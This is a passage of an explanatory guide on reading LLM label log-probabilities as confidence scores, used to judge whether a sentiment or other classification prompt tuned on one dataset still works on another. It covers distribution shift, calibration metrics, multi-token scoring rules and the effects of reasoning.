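# Log-probability as a test of whether an LLM classifier's prompt works on new data

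## The problem: a prompt tested on one dataset and used on another

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text. Given a written instruction, called a prompt, it can also work as a classifier, which assigns each document one label from a fixed list. For example, an analyst might want to sort customer reviews into positive, neutral and negative. She has a few dozen labelled reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop. She tries several prompts on them and keeps the one that labels the most reviews correctly. She then runs this prompt on thousands of unlabelled reviews from Yelp, a site where people mostly rate restaurants and other local businesses. She knows how accurate the prompt is on the Flipkart reviews, but to learn how accurate it is on Yelp, she would have to label Yelp reviews by hand.

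Suppose an analyst has a prompt that was written, optimised or tested on labelled examples from Flipkart (the source data), and she wants to use it on new, usually unlabelled inputs from Yelp (the target data). The model computes a probability for each label it chooses, which can be read as its confidence. If confidence dropped whenever the prompt stopped working, the analyst could detect the failure without labelling any target data. Whether this works depends on how the target data differ from the source data and on what exactly she wants to detect.

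### How a prompt makes a classifier

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. A classification prompt sets up the text so that the next token is likely to be a label. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) includes two kinds of sentiment prompt. Some leave a sentence unfinished after the review, such as "All in all, the film was", so that the next word gives the sentiment. Others state the task and list the permitted answers, "negative; positive".

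The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a log-probability of about −0.11, 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.01 gives −4.61, so a value nearer zero means a more probable token. Logarithms are convenient when a label takes several tokens, because you can add the tokens' log-probabilities instead of multiplying their probabilities.

Suppose that after one review the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60, "negative" 0.15 and "neutral" 0.05, with the remaining 0.20 spread over all other tokens. Dividing each of the three by their sum, 0.80, makes them add up to one and gives "positive" 0.75. Under the simplest of several scoring rules, this is the label confidence. It depends on the model, the prompt and the review. The source data affect it only through the prompt's wording and any examples in it, so the calculation doesn't compare the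 new review with the old ones.

### What "new" means for a model trained on much of the web

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a distribution other than some reference distribution. For a classifier trained from scratch, the reference is the training set. An LLM's training data make a poor reference because they are vast and very probably include many Yelp reviews, so hardly any customer review would count as new. They are also mostly unpublished, so nobody outside the developer could check. The usable reference is the source data, so a Yelp review is OOD for a prompt tested on Flipkart, even if the model was trained on many Yelp reviews.

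Distribution shift is any difference between source and target data in the inputs, the mix of labels, or the labels themselves. Moving from product reviews to restaurant reviews changes the inputs, such as the vocabulary and the complaints, but an angry review is still negative. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the standard name "covariate shift" for changes like this that preserve the labels, and "semantic shift" for the appearance of classes the classifier has never had to assign.

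The mix of labels can change while the task stays the same. Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo hospital admission notes and asked whether the patient had recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility (*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*). Human readers answered yes for 7.5% of notes in one Maryland health system and 4.5% in another.

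Changes in the labels are the hardest to deal with, because a label can keep its name but change its meaning. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) uses three hate-speech datasets, all reduced to "hate" and "not hate". One covers only hate against women and immigrants. Another originally had a third label for merely offensive language, and about 70% of its examples now marked "hate" are tweets that most annotators called offensive and at least one called hate. A prompt tuned to that dataset will apply the same broad definition of hate to the next one.

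Log-probability also cannot reveal a shift when only the meaning of the labels changes. *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. Its annotators filed questions about companies under "human beings", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not have guessed from the label names. When an automatic search over labelled examples found this rule and added it to the prompt, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 91.4% within three rounds. Suppose a second dataset contains the same questions, but its annotators file companies under "entities". With the same prompt and inputs, the log-probabilities would be identical. Accuracy would fall, but no score computed from the model's output could show it.

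### How much accuracy a prompt loses

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, tested how well prompts chosen on one dataset work on another. They took 16 datasets from six tasks and paired each one, as source, with every other dataset in its task as target, which made 30 pairs. They found prompts with APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which shows an LLM some labelled examples, asks it to infer the instruction behind them, and keeps the candidate that does best on further labelled examples. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, from early 2023. For sentiment, each search used 36 examples to write six prompts and 36 more to choose among them, and the researchers repeated it five times with fresh samples.

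Their comparison holds the target dataset fixed. On Yelp, for example, they compare a prompt optimised on Flipkart with a "native" prompt optimised on Yelp itself. This matters because a score may fall from source to target only because the target is harder. Flipkart prompts scored 85.1% on Flipkart and 69.1% on Yelp, a fall of 16 points, but native Yelp prompts reached only 79.7% on Yelp. So about 5 of the 16 points reflect the difficulty of Yelp, and the other 11 come from optimising the prompt on Flipkart instead of Yelp.

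The results vary widely between pairs. The table gives six of them as percentages. The last row is F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer, and the other rows are accuracy.

| Prompt optimised on | Tested on | Transferred prompt | Native prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipkart (product reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | 69.1 | 79.7 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | Flipkart (product reviews) | 85.6 | 85.1 |
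| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | ANLI (an adversarial version) | 45.4 | 46.0 |
| PIQA (commonsense questions) | OpenbookQA (commonsense questions) | 69.2 | 80.1 |
| OpenbookQA | SocialIQA (commonsense questions) | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| DROP, questions with numerical answers | DROP, questions answered in words | 20.1 | 63.1 |

MNLI and ANLI, the pair that researchers built to be difficult, show almost no gap. Prompts from OpenbookQA did better on SocialIQA than SocialIQA's own prompts, perhaps because OpenbookQA has the most varied wording of the three commonsense sets and so produces more general instructions. Performance collapses in the last row because the prompt was optimised on numerical questions. The published example asks for "a numerical value", which is useless when the answer is a name.

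The Flipkart figure has a similar cause. The best Flipkart prompt asks the model to classify reviews as positive or negative, but Yelp also has neutral reviews, so a model that follows the prompt must get every neutral review wrong. Part of the best-known gap in this literature therefore comes from mismatched label sets, which the analyst could have spotted by reading her prompt. The spread between runs is consistent with this. Transferred Flipkart prompts varied by ± 8.7 points on Yelp and native ones by ± 0.7, so some of the Flipkart prompts must have transferred quite well and others badly.

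Li, Wang and colleagues examined whether the data alone could predict which pairs of datasets prompts would transfer badly between. They measured how far the datasets' label mixes differed and how similar their vocabularies were. On sentiment, the source closest to the target by these measures was generally also the best one. The label measure failed on commonsense questions, and they left the explanation open. Their remedy, Generalized Prompt Optimization (GPO), labels the target inputs with several prompts, keeps the inputs on which enough of the prompts agree, and repeats the prompt search on source and target examples together. With Yelp as the source, GPO raised accuracy on Flipkart from 78.4% to 80.5%, compared with 85.1% for prompts optimised with real Flipkart labels.

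Later studies come close to this design. The one nearest to the analyst's case is the hospital study, which used the same prompt in two health systems. Accuracy fell only from 98% in the first system to 93% in the second, but the positive predictive value, the share of "yes" answers that were right, fell from 78% to 40%. Part of that drop occurred because true cases were rarer in the second system, so false alarms made up a larger share of the "yes" answers. Even with the first system's error rates, the lower prevalence would have reduced the value to about 67%. The rest of the drop came from more frequent false alarms, but the second system also ran a slightly later version of GPT-4 Turbo, and its human labels may have been worse. When Goodman and colleagues reread the 41 notes that a revised prompt had apparently misclassified as "yes" there, they judged the model's answer correct on 35.

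Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, found a larger fall when they used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to sort patients' messages into eight kinds of request. Its weighted F1 was 0.585 on messages from one Chinese hospital and 0.389 on messages from a nationwide platform. Weighted F1 balances missed cases against false alarms in each class, then averages over the classes by size. Neither medical study tested a native prompt, so we can't tell whether the scores fell because the prompt fit the new data badly or because the new data was harder to classify.

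Studies of optimised prompts do compare prompts, but mostly on reasoning tasks. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and on a set of arithmetic problems, then tested them on puzzles with five or seven objects and on other arithmetic sets. On Phi-3.5-Mini, prompts from one optimiser, REVOLVE, did worse than a fixed instruction to reason step by step on all six target sets. On Llama-3.1-8B, optimised prompts beat the same fixed instruction by wide margins on the object-tracking puzzles. All the prompts had been optimised on a third model, so the effect of changing the data can't be separated from the effect of changing the model. *TRPrompt* (2025) reports that several methods for training a model to write prompts all lost accuracy when moved from one mathematics benchmark to another.

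By contrast, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy varied little when the inputs changed. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, they classified Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, from musical instruments to pet supplies, using equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative reviews. Accuracy averaged 0.70 across the categories, with a standard deviation of only 0.015. These figures pool prompted models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) with trained classifiers, but they suggest that a change of subject matter may have little effect on accuracy when the labels and their proportions stay the same.

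Two other effects can be mistaken for distribution shift. One is overfitting, in which a prompt suits the examples used to select it. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, optimised prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini and tested them on held-out questions from the same benchmarks. The average gain was 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the held-out ones. An analyst who compares her validation score on Flipkart with a score on Yelp would count any such gap as shift.

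The other effect is chance, since the sentiment test sets of 2023 had 150 reviews each, which gives a single accuracy figure a standard error of three to four points. Picking the best of many prompts makes this worse. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested 36 prompts on a set of online comments, including some produced by APE and GPO, and measured accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst. The best prompt scored 1.9 points higher than the starting prompt. If none of the 36 had been any better than the starting prompt, the highest-scoring one would still have gained 2.7 points on average by chance.

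The gap appears for some pairs of datasets but not others. Its size on the strongest current models is uncertain, because nearly all the measurements come from small or older models. Better models should handle unfamiliar wording more easily, but it is harder to see how they could guess a labelling convention like TREC's.

### Three questions for one score

People who look at confidence on unlabelled data usually want to know one of three things.

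- **Is this answer wrong?** This concerns a single item, and it matters to someone who can pass doubtful answers to a human reader.
- **Is this input of a new kind?** This also concerns a single item, but it is about where the item came from, whatever the model answered.
- **Has accuracy on the whole batch fallen?** This concerns the batch, and it is what the analyst must know before she uses the prompt on Yelp at all.

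For a prompt tested on product reviews, a restaurant review is a new kind of input, but almost any prompt will correctly label one that complains about cold soup and a rude waiter. A sarcastic product review ("Great phone, lasted two whole days") is easy to get wrong, even though the prompt was tested on product reviews. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same across a whole batch of new inputs, as it does with the Amazon categories.

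The reverse can happen too. Suppose a prompt correctly classifies 95% of positive product reviews and 60% of neutral ones. Its accuracy is 91.5% on source data with nine positive reviews for every neutral one, but 77.5% on a batch that is half positive and half neutral. Accuracy drops even though every review in the batch could have come from the source data and the prompt is as accurate on each type as before.

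Li, Lu and colleagues distinguish between the first two questions. A classifier's uncertainty, they argue, is about which of the known labels to assign, while OOD detection is about whether the input came from outside the training distribution. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if it has the features that separate dogs from cats. An ambiguous picture of a real cat can get low confidence even though it belongs to the training distribution. They were writing about image classifiers, which had at least been trained on the reference data. Their argument applies at least as strongly to an LLM's label confidence, which also measures how much the model favours one label over the others on a fixed list.

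### Measuring whether a score works

Researchers judge confidence scores by two properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a score ranks one group above another, such as right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. For example, about 80% of answers given with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each point on the curve belongs to one threshold and gives the share of right answers that score above it (true positives) and the share of wrong answers that do (false positives). The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. For the question about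 new inputs, the two groups are source and target inputs instead of right and wrong answers. In one failure case, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used a score based on its internal features to flag pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance.

The false-positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold is set low enough to accept 95% of the right ones, so a lower rate is better.

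For calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, and it then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

The Brier score is the mean of (c − r)², where c is the confidence in an answer and r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and, as with ECE, lower is better.

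An example with five answers shows that the two properties are separate. Three answers are right and two are wrong, so accuracy is 60%. Each answer is scored in two different ways.

| | Right? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Answer 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Answer 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Answer 4 | no | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Answer 5 | no | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
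| False positives at 95% true positives | | 0% | 100% |
| Average confidence | | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| ECE | | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Score A ranks the answers perfectly, so checking the two least confident ones by hand would find both errors. But its average is a poor estimate of accuracy, at 97% for a batch that is 60% right. Score B estimates the accuracy exactly but doesn't help find the errors. B has the better Brier score, so a good Brier score does not guarantee a useful ranking.

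Score B also shows why calibration on source data is weak evidence about the target. An analyst could produce such a score without any confidence estimate from the model, by assigning the source accuracy of 0.60 to every answer. The score would have an ECE of zero on the source, but if accuracy fell to 40% on the target, it would still be 0.60 for every answer.

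## How to read a confidence score from label probabilities

The usual confidence score comes from the probability that the model gives each allowed label. To compute it, the analyst fixes the form of the answer, reads the log-probability of every allowed label, adds up the token log-probabilities for labels with several tokens, and scales the resulting probabilities so that they sum to one. Analysts can do the last two steps in more than one way, and the choice can change the score and even the predicted label.

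### Fixing the answer format

Even if the prompt ends with "Sentiment:", a chat model may start with "The review is" or a formatting mark instead of a label. The analyst therefore asks for the label alone, ends every prompt the same way, and reads the probabilities at the position where the label should begin. Many models also have separate tokens for "positive" with and without a leading space. If she looks up the wrong one, she will find a low probability for a label that the model was about to write.

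With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, a user can attach each allowed label to the prompt in turn and read the probabilities of that label's tokens, without waiting for the model to choose a label. The Python library cappr, made for this kind of classification, returns the log-probability of each label token given the prompt and the label's earlier tokens. By default, its classifier then scales the labels' probabilities to sum to one, but users can turn this off.

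A common shortcut is to rename the labels A, B and C, so that each takes one token and a single probability reading is enough. Cook and Song (2026) found in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* that this lowered accuracy by three to six percentage points on average. An analyst who tested her prompt with full label names should keep them.

### Scoring labels of several tokens

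Take a label y made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, and let ℓᵢ be the log-probability of token tᵢ given the prompt, the review and the label's earlier tokens. The most direct rule, total likelihood, adds them up:

s(y) = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

The exponential of this sum is the probability that the model writes exactly this label. Each extra token multiplies in another probability of at most one, so long labels tend to score lower than short ones. Length normalisation counteracts this by taking the average:

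s(y) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

A milder version, which Google researchers introduced for machine translation, divides the sum by ((5 + n) / 6)^0.6 instead of n. The divisor is only 1.10 for a label of two tokens and 1.36 for one of five. Under all three rules, the label confidence of the predicted label ŷ is its share of the total over all allowed labels:

label confidence = exp s(ŷ) / Σ exp s(y)

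The probability tree does the scaling earlier. Labels that begin with the same token share a branch, which forks where they part. At each fork, the rule divides a token's probability by the total probability of all the tokens that would continue an allowed label. It then multiplies the results along the branch:

confidence in y = Πᵢ [ p(tᵢ) / Σ p(c) ], where c runs over the permitted tokens at position i

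Suppose the allowed labels are "positive", "very positive" and "very negative", with one token per word. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.40 and "very" 0.50. After "very", it gives "positive" 0.70 and "negative" 0.20. Reading only the first token cannot work here, since two labels with opposite meanings both begin with "very". The four rules give these confidences:

| Scoring rule | "positive" | "very positive" | "very negative" |
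|---|---|---|---|
| Total likelihood | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Length normalisation | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Google's milder version | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Probability tree | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

Length normalisation changes the predicted label to "very positive" and doubles the confidence in "very negative". The probability tree gives scores close to those from total likelihood, but not identical, because 10% of the probability after "very" goes to words that don't complete a label. This lowers the total likelihood of the two long labels, whereas the tree excludes those words and rescales the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after "very" to sum to 1.

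A worse problem with length normalisation is that it inflates the scores of labels whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, one label is "NOT ENOUGH INFO", and once the model has written "NOT", the rest is practically certain. Suppose "NOT" has a probability of 0.10 and each of two further tokens has a probability of about 1. The label's total likelihood is 0.10, but its length-normalised score is the cube root of that, 0.46, even though the two extra tokens carry no information about the claim.

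Cook and Song therefore also tested versions that count only decision tokens, the ones at which some allowed labels diverge. With Qwen 3.5 9B, plain length normalisation gave an ECE of 0.328, compared with 0.053 for the decision-only version. With Gemma 4 E4B and answers in JSON (a structured text format), plain length normalisation reduced accuracy to 0.508, compared with 0.713 for the decision-only version. Skipping the other tokens also cuts computing steps by 88% to 96% on the three datasets with the most labels.

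If one label is the beginning of another, as with "refund" and "refund status", the score also has to include the probability of the token that ends the answer. Otherwise the shorter label's score includes the probability of both labels.

### What scaling hides

Now suppose that the only labels are "positive" and "negative", each one token long, and that the model gives two reviews these log-probabilities:

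| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "positive" | −0.22 | −3.0 |
| Log-probability of "negative" | −2.10 | −5.0 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.803 | 0.050 |
| Probability of "negative" | 0.122 | 0.007 |
| Label mass | 0.925 | 0.057 |
| Label confidence | 0.868 | 0.881 |

Label confidence is slightly higher for the second review, even though the model would begin its answer with one of the two labels only about 6% of the time. With two labels, the score depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities, a and b:

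label confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The difference is 1.88 for the first review and 2.00 for the second. Subtracting the same amount, however large, from both log-probabilities would shrink the label mass without changing the label confidence.

The missing 94% of the probability could have gone to formatting. Cook and Song found that models with unconstrained output sometimes began with a bullet point, "Answer:" or formatting marks. In that case, the model may still classify the review correctly despite the low label mass. But the probability could also have gone to "neutral" or "mixed". The analyst's Flipkart prompt allows only "positive" and "negative", and Yelp has neutral reviews. Label mass might drop for those reviews while label confidence stays high, which would make label mass more useful for detecting the missing label.

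There is little evidence on whether this happens in practice, and the closest is indirect. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five open models on four classification tasks and measured how well two scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. The scores were label confidence and the raw probability of the chosen label, which equals label confidence multiplied by label mass. If low label mass were a reliable sign of error, the raw probability should have ranked the answers better, but it did worse in 18 of the 20 comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B on yes/no questions about a passage, the raw probability had an AUROC of 0.457, worse than chance, against 0.788 for label confidence. The two exceptions were other models on the same yes/no questions, where the scores differed by at most 0.018.

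So label mass mostly added noise in these tests. But Xie and colleagues tested it only as part of a product with another score, which can hide any signal in label mass itself. They also didn't compare a source dataset with a target, so their results don't show whether label mass drops on new data.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, used average label mass to decide which of four prompt layouts a model understood best. They excluded the version of Gemma 3 27B without instruction training from that test because it put so little probability on the labels that none appeared among its 20 most probable tokens. This supports reading a very low average as a sign that the model isn't doing the task at all, but it doesn't show that low label mass on a single review means a wrong answer.

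The analyst can store label mass next to label confidence without another model call. When label mass is low, she should check which tokens the rest of the probability went to, because a formatting mark and the word "neutral" require different fixes.

### Other ways to get a confidence score

Reading label probabilities is one of several ways to measure a model's confidence. The analyst can also prompt the model to rate its confidence in words or numbers, which researchers call verbal confidence. She can run the prompt several times with some randomness and count how often the most common label appears. Or she can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "True". This last method, called P(True), requires access to token probabilities, as label confidence does.

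Cook and Song compared all of these on eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their five datasets, which have between 3 and 151 labels each, are bank customers' queries, requests to a virtual assistant, newsgroup posts, film reviews and FEVER. The table gives averages over the datasets and nine of the models, excluding the two smallest Llama models, whose accuracy was below 0.55 under every method.

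| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated on a five-point scale, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Total likelihood | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Length normalisation | 0.723 | 0.759 | 0.213 |
| Length normalisation, decision tokens only | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 |
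| Probability tree | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.223 |
| Letters in place of label names | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |

Scores based on token probabilities are clearly the best at finding wrong answers, as measured by AUROC. The choice among the scoring rules hardly changes AUROC, and it doesn't affect accuracy except for the switch to letters.

The scoring methods rank differently on calibration. The five-point scale has the lowest average ECE, although it is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The likelihood scores are badly overconfident. Total likelihood has an ECE of 0.223, not much better than the 0.277 that would result from giving every answer a confidence of 1. For Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, the corresponding figures were 0.192 and 0.199, so nearly all its total-likelihood confidences must have been close to 1. They still ranked the answers with an AUROC of 0.763. Rounding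 such scores to two decimals will discard most of their information, so analysts should keep the log-probabilities. The next section covers how to correct the overconfidence.

Sampling did badly partly because Cook and Song drew their samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model gives two one-token labels probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13, squaring turns these into 0.98 and 0.02, and all ten samples have about an 80% chance of agreeing. Most reviews then tie at a confidence of 100%. A single reading of the probabilities would have given the same information.

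Cook and Song used one prompt per method and dataset, so their results don't show how much the numbers would change if the prompt were reworded. The verbal methods also needed different prompts from the likelihood methods, which mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of the score. There was no distribution shift, because they took each dataset by itself without first choosing a prompt on another one. The study is therefore about ranking answers within a dataset and cannot show whether confidence falls when a prompt stops working.

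### Why stated confidence clusters on a few values

Stated confidence has a low AUROC because models give so few different values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The model gave only eight different values over the whole dataset, and more than half the time it answered exactly 95%. They saw the same pattern with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on three other datasets.

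This makes it hard to choose a threshold. Sending the least confident 23.6% of sentences to a human gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% required sending 39.7%, because there was no confidence value between those two thresholds. Weighting each digit the model could have written by its probability produced 630 different values on SST-2 and reduced the share needed for 98% to 28.1%. But this weighting requires token probabilities, and anyone who has those can score the labels directly.

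Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found an even more extreme case, in which over 98% of the confidence percentages Gemma 4 31B gave on one set of difficult multiple-choice questions were exactly 100. In his main experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence, then later saw the answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Across four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Log-probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well. They also separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68. When Kumaran used all the scores together to predict correctness, stated confidence typically added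 only about 2% of the explained variation.

Merdjanovska and colleagues got the opposite order on AUROC. For Qwen3-32B, averaged over their four datasets, stated confidence scored 0.661 and the probability of the label token scored 0.623. Cook and Song tested the same model and found 0.703 for a stated percentage and 0.772 for total likelihood. The two studies share only one dataset and used different prompts, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. But Merdjanovska and colleagues found a small advantage for token probabilities, 0.723 to 0.713, when they measured accuracy as a function of how many answers they rejected. Overall, the evidence favours label probabilities for ranking answers, but the advantage isn't guaranteed on a new task. An analyst with a few dozen labelled reviews can compare the scores on them before choosing one.

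### The text before the label changes the score

A label's probability depends on all the text before it, including parts of the prompt unrelated to the review. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They had five open models answer questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset combinations, and recorded which answers were right. Then they placed each answer after different texts and read its token probabilities again, while the questions, the answers and their correctness stayed the same.

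In one version, the model saw only the question and the word "Answer:". In the other, it saw the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. The average score, a geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, was 0.149 in the first version and 0.732 in the second. The ranking also improved, with AUROC rising in all 20 combinations, from an average of 0.568 to 0.757.

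Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for only a short guess raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when the answer came after "Answer:" in the model's turn. Asking for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking, although it raised the average score from 0.663 to 0.732. The short-guess instruction probably helped because the model could just as well answer a bare question in a full sentence. A short answer then gets a low probability because of its form, as a label does when the model is about to write a bullet point.

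Classification is less prone to this problem when the prompt lists the labels. Kim and Kang repeated the test with lettered options, where both prompts asked for a letter, and the change in AUROC shrank to 0.043 on average. For four of the five models, the change in ECE was 0.057 or less. But for Qwen3.5-9B it was 0.343 on one dataset and 0.148 on the other, so listing the labels doesn't guarantee a stable score.

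For her comparison between Flipkart and Yelp, the whole prompt therefore has to stay the same, including any hidden system message and the exact characters before the label. Suppose she recorded her Flipkart scores in a notebook, and the company's software adds a line of instructions before it classifies the Yelp reviews. Average confidence could rise or fall without any distribution shift, and a threshold she chose under one version may be useless under the other.

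The review is also part of the text before the label. Yelp reviews may be longer than Flipkart reviews, or contain lists and line breaks that make a one-word answer less natural. So even with an identical prompt, the score may change mostly because the new reviews are written in a different form, not because they are harder or easier to classify.

### What happens when the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the label's probability depends on that reasoning as well as on the review. If the reasoning ends with "so the customer is disappointed", the model will almost certainly answer "negative", whether or not the customer was.

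The effect is easier to see in a formula. Let x be the prompt with the review, and r one possible chain of reasoning. The probability that the model ends up with label y is a sum over all the chains it might write:

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

The label's probability after one chain of thought is conditional on that chain. It leaves out the model's uncertainty about the review, because that uncertainty now affects which chain the model generates. Suppose seven of ten chains lead to "negative" and three to "positive", and each ends with a label probability of 0.99. The score is then just as high in the three runs that contradict the model's usual answer. Agreement among the ten runs is 0.7, which is a much better measure of how certain the model is.

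Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches and the model answered 3. The probability of the wrong answer rose as the reasoning converged on it, and ended higher than it was without reasoning. Across their tests, reasoning usually improved accuracy but made the answer's token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This decline was larger for a model trained to reason than for one only prompted to reason. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable.

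Sampling did poorly in Cook and Song's comparison, in apparent conflict with that last result, because their models answered without reasoning. Each new sample was just another draw of a label whose probability was already known. When a model reasons first, each sample can follow a different chain of reasoning, so the samples together contain information that the label probability from any single response doesn't.

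In text-only models, saturation depends on the model family. Müller and colleagues read label probabilities after the reasoning on multiple-choice questions. For gpt-oss and Magistral, open models from OpenAI and Mistral, nearly all the probability fell on one option. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 it stayed spread out, and these models were calibrated about as well as models without reasoning training, or better. They also noticed that the reasoning of gpt-oss and Magistral settles on an option early, while that of the other two compares several. They suspect differences in training but couldn't test this because the companies don't publish the details.

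*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports token-based confidences above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, while the share of five samples that agreed ranged from 0.14 to 0.75. Calibration worsened with each additional step of reasoning, although the only available measure of early steps was whether the final answer was correct.

The reasoning may still contain some of the lost information. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) compares scores that use only the answer's tokens with scores that use every token the model wrote. The full-text scores had the lower ECE for every combination of model and dataset, though some differences were within the margin of error. An occasional improbable step in the reasoning was a useful sign that the answer was wrong.

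*CALIBER* (2026) treats a model's confidence before reasoning as an estimate of how likely it is to solve a problem of this kind, and its confidence after reasoning as an estimate of whether the particular answer it reached is correct. An analyst who compares average confidence on two datasets should therefore measure it at the same stage, before or after reasoning, on both.

Turning reasoning off may be the simplest solution for a classifier, if accuracy on the source data doesn't suffer. In *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier* (2025), models labelled texts less well when they could reason first than when they answered with a single token. That study used older models, and reasoning could well help on harder tasks. If she needs reasoning, she can run the prompt several times and count the labels, but this costs several times as much. The clearest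 evidence on saturation comes from images, science and mathematics, so it is still unclear how large the effect is on something like restaurant reviews.

### Which models provide log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token, but the provider of a commercial model decides whether users can see these probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as services that return no log-probabilities. Yet Kumaran computed his scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and *MoVa* (2025), a study of how to classify the morals and values expressed in text, uses log-probabilities from GPT models. Access evidently varies between models from the same company, and it may change over time. The analyst should check the documentation for the exact model she plans to use, then make a test call to confirm. If the model returns no log-probabilities,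 she can use stated confidence and sampling instead, or switch to an open model and test her prompt again there.

Having access to only some token probabilities can inflate the confidence score. *MoVa* reads only the 20 most probable tokens and sets the confidence to 1.0 if the chosen label is among them and the opposite label isn't. In the second review above, "negative" had a probability of 0.007 and could easily have missed the list. The confidence would then have been 1.0 instead of 0.88, on the review where the two labels had the lowest combined probability.

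A safer approach is to calculate a range. A missing label can't be more probable than the last token on the list. If that token has a probability of 0.008, the confidence in "positive" is at least 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.008), or 0.86. The analyst can record the confidence as between 0.86 and 1, and treat reviews with a wide range separately.

The same review may also get slightly different confidence scores when it is scored again. When Kim and Kang scored identical answers in different batches, the results differed by up to 0.010. Cook and Song processed one text at a time to limit such effects, but still warn of small differences between graphics processors. If most confidences lie between 0.99 and 1, a difference of 0.010 is enough to reorder them.

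Providers of commercial models may also update a model without changing its name, as happened between the two health systems in the hospital study. Before the analyst blames the Yelp reviews for a drop in confidence, she should rescore a hundred Flipkart reviews with the same prompt, on the same day she scores the Yelp reviews. If the Flipkart scores have changed too, the new data can't be the only cause.

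## How to measure and correct miscalibration

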